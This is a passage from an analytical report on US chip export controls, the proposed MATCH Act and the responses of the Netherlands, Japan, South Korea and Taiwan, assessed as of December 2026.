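Allied officials have also watched Washington relax its own controls. In December 2025, months after agreeing to license Nvidia's H20 chip, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than the roughly 800,000 AI processors Huawei reportedly shipped in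 all of 2025.

Tan explains that this offends allies because the Netherlands had agreed, at high commercial cost, to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and Washington then let an American company sell China the H200, which TSMC cannot make without those machines. Japan and Taiwan made similar sacrifices, and Tan expects that they "will not comply with the BIS indefinitely" if the United States keeps changing the rules to suit itself.

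A government could defend selling chips to China while withholding chipmaking machines, because chips go out of date much sooner and leave China dependent on the next purchase. The policy is harder to defend as fair, because the sales it permits go to an American company, while those it forbids would mostly have gone to Dutch and Japanese companies.

Sales have been smaller than the approvals. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Eastland reports, however, that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. In Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. From Eastland's description, the bill would apparently leave H200 sales to the administration's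 discretion.

The second inconsistency is the affiliates rule, which Washington suspended about six weeks after issuing it, in exchange for Chinese rare earths. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November to 10 January 2027. By then the Dutch had been through the Nexperia crisis, which the rule had helped cause.

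The timing fits the view that this damaged Washington's credibility, since both allies last widened their controls before the H20 licences and the truce. But the Bureau's inactivity since December 2024 would also explain the timing, because it gave the allies nothing new to match. The effect on allied firms is clearer. ASML's supporters can now cite Nvidia's chip sales whenever Washington asks for restraint, and IO+ lists those sales among the critics' main grievances.

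### Tariffs and threats

The Trump administration has been in trade disputes with the governments whose cooperation it needs. It announced broad tariffs in April 2025, and that summer the European Union negotiated a trade agreement with it at Turnberry, Scotland. According to Digi24, Washington has still not fully applied the promised tariff cuts on steel and aluminium. Japan also reached an agreement, but the basis for it changed in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled the earlier "reciprocal" tariffs unconstitutional and Trump announced a new general tariff of 10 per cent, to rise to 15. A reporter described these events at a press conference held by METI, the Japanese industry ministry, which also runs export controls (*Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2026). METI's record of a press conference three days later shows that the ministry then asked Washington not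 to treat Japan less favourably than the agreement provided.

Benson and Linafelter also cite recurring American threats to invade a NATO ally and recent presidential remarks about Japan. They argue that domestic politics in the Netherlands and Japan now discourage closer cooperation with Washington, especially if it requires binding legal changes. They think allies may also fear that refusing American export rules would bring new tariffs or the loss of weapons and intelligence.

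A Dutch politician gains little at home by helping an administration that threatens Europe, but a government that depends on American weapons has strong reasons not to provoke it. Both pressures were evident when EU trade ministers met in late November. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, criticised the bill in public but reportedly asked the ministers to handle it discreetly to avoid a backlash from Washington. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined by video, and someone briefed on the exchange called it very confrontational.

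### Positions in early December 2026

The Dutch government's opposition has hardened since the autumn. In late September Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that after talks with Trump and members of Congress he was confident of reaching a workable agreement, according to Hamamoto, who cites Bloomberg. By 18 November the foreign ministry was calling the bill's reach unacceptable. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch focus was "on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", Zhang reports. UA.News's *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that on 4 December, after the bill had been cleared for the defence package, Jetten called it very unwise, said existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary, and promised to write to Congress. The government has also said it will ask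 Washington not to enforce the bill if it passes.

Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, opposed the law in person in Beijing. If it takes effect anyway, the Dutch can remind China of this, which would help direct any retaliation at Washington.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has urged the EU to try everything from appeals to Trump to direct lobbying of Congress, including by companies. Other member states expressed support. Šefčovič has said publicly that allies should discuss and agree on export controls instead of having them imposed. European governments were slow to respond, however. Someone in the industry told Politico that they had only recently grasped the scale of the problem, having hoped for months that Trump's more relaxed approach to chip controls would stop the bill. Senator Ricketts told Politico that he would not change the bill to protect European industry.

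The EU could use its 1996 Blocking Statute against the MATCH Act. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, chiefly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue for damages. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the annex, and the member states and the European Parliament could object. The statute has protected companies poorly. The EU added the revived American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large firms such as Total left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American market and banks. ASML would be in a worse position because it also needs American components. If the MATCH Act were added to the annex, ASML would have to break European law or lose those components, unless the Commission allowed it to comply. Šefčovič's request for discretion suggests that the Commission is in no hurry to try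 this.

Japan has been quieter. According to Digi24, Japanese officials and companies worry about the bill's scope but hope lobbying will persuade Congress to drop the harshest parts. Hamamoto checked the industry ministry's list of rule changes on 4 October and found no 2026 amendment aimed at chipmaking equipment. Japan seems to be trying to soften the bill without adopting matching controls in advance or attacking it in public. Its dispute with China over Taiwan gives it more reason than the Netherlands has to stay close to the United States.

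South Korea's interests are divided. Samsung and SK hynix run large memory plants in China, and the MATCH Act could make it harder to upgrade them, according to 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. The bill would also slow CXMT and YMTC, which could help the two Korean companies keep their lead. It would exempt their existing plants, but at the end of 2025 the Bureau withdrew standing permissions from three such plants, including Korean ones, so they now need licences for equipment they used to receive without them. Seoul therefore has reason to wonder how long any exemption earned by matching American rules would last.

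Taiwan would have less to do under the bill because it makes few of the disputed machines. Its largest chip company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's processors and so profits from the American chip sales that annoy the Dutch.

### Worn-out goodwill or compliance under protest

One reading of this record is that repeated American requests have exhausted the allies. Each round caused ministers political trouble at home, and the next demand came before that trouble had ended. The opposite reading is that allies always resist in public but comply when Washington presses hard enough, so Dutch protests routinely precede a Dutch rule.

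The record up to spring 2025 suggests that the two allied governments were not tiring of new export controls. The third Dutch round came faster than the first two, even though it covered far more kinds of equipment. Both governments have refused to restrict named companies and servicing since the first round, so their refusal isn't a sign of fatigue either.

After that, the evidence is hard to use because the allies and the Bureau both stopped adding controls. Tariffs, the chip sales and the Nexperia dispute also fell in the same period, so even a clear loss of goodwill could not be attributed to staged requests. Comparing the two main allies helps a little. The Netherlands and Japan have faced a similar series of requests, but the Dutch are leading a public campaign while the Japanese are lobbying quietly. Fatigue from the number of requests should have affected both countries similarly,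 so the difference probably comes from their security situations and from ASML's importance to the Dutch economy.

The compliance reading has better support but is overstated. The Dutch adopted the American rule on the two ASML models but seem to have kept much of the trade. In the Nexperia case, the Dutch government gave way to both Washington and Beijing within four months, moving quickly when an American rule threatened the company and retreating after China stopped shipments of its chips. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments defied Washington outright.

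Public statements cannot show which reading is right, because both predict loud opposition while Congress is still deciding. Licensing decisions are better evidence. If the Dutch began refusing more immersion sales, the effect should appear in ASML's quarterly figures for China within a few months. So far the figures suggest otherwise. China's share of sales rose in the third quarter of 2026, although some of those machines need no licence and buyers may have ordered them long before.

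If the bill becomes law, the way allies comply will be the best test of whether their resistance is only for show or they are exhausted. A government resisting for show will likely adopt its own controls before the deadline, perhaps with as little publicity as in January 2023. An exhausted government would be more likely to let the deadline pass, leave Washington to enforce its rules against ASML or Tokyo Electron, and do little to help. Waiting for a friendlier Congress is a poor option for either. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Lau and colleagues, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, is one of the bill's original sponsors.

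Even if the Dutch and Japanese promptly matched US controls, that would show only that the threat had worked. The Act cannot compel them to share intelligence about front companies, inspect their own exporters closely, or suggest controls on the next generation of machines before Washington asks. If they stopped doing these things, that would be better evidence of lost goodwill than Berendsen's remarks in Beijing.
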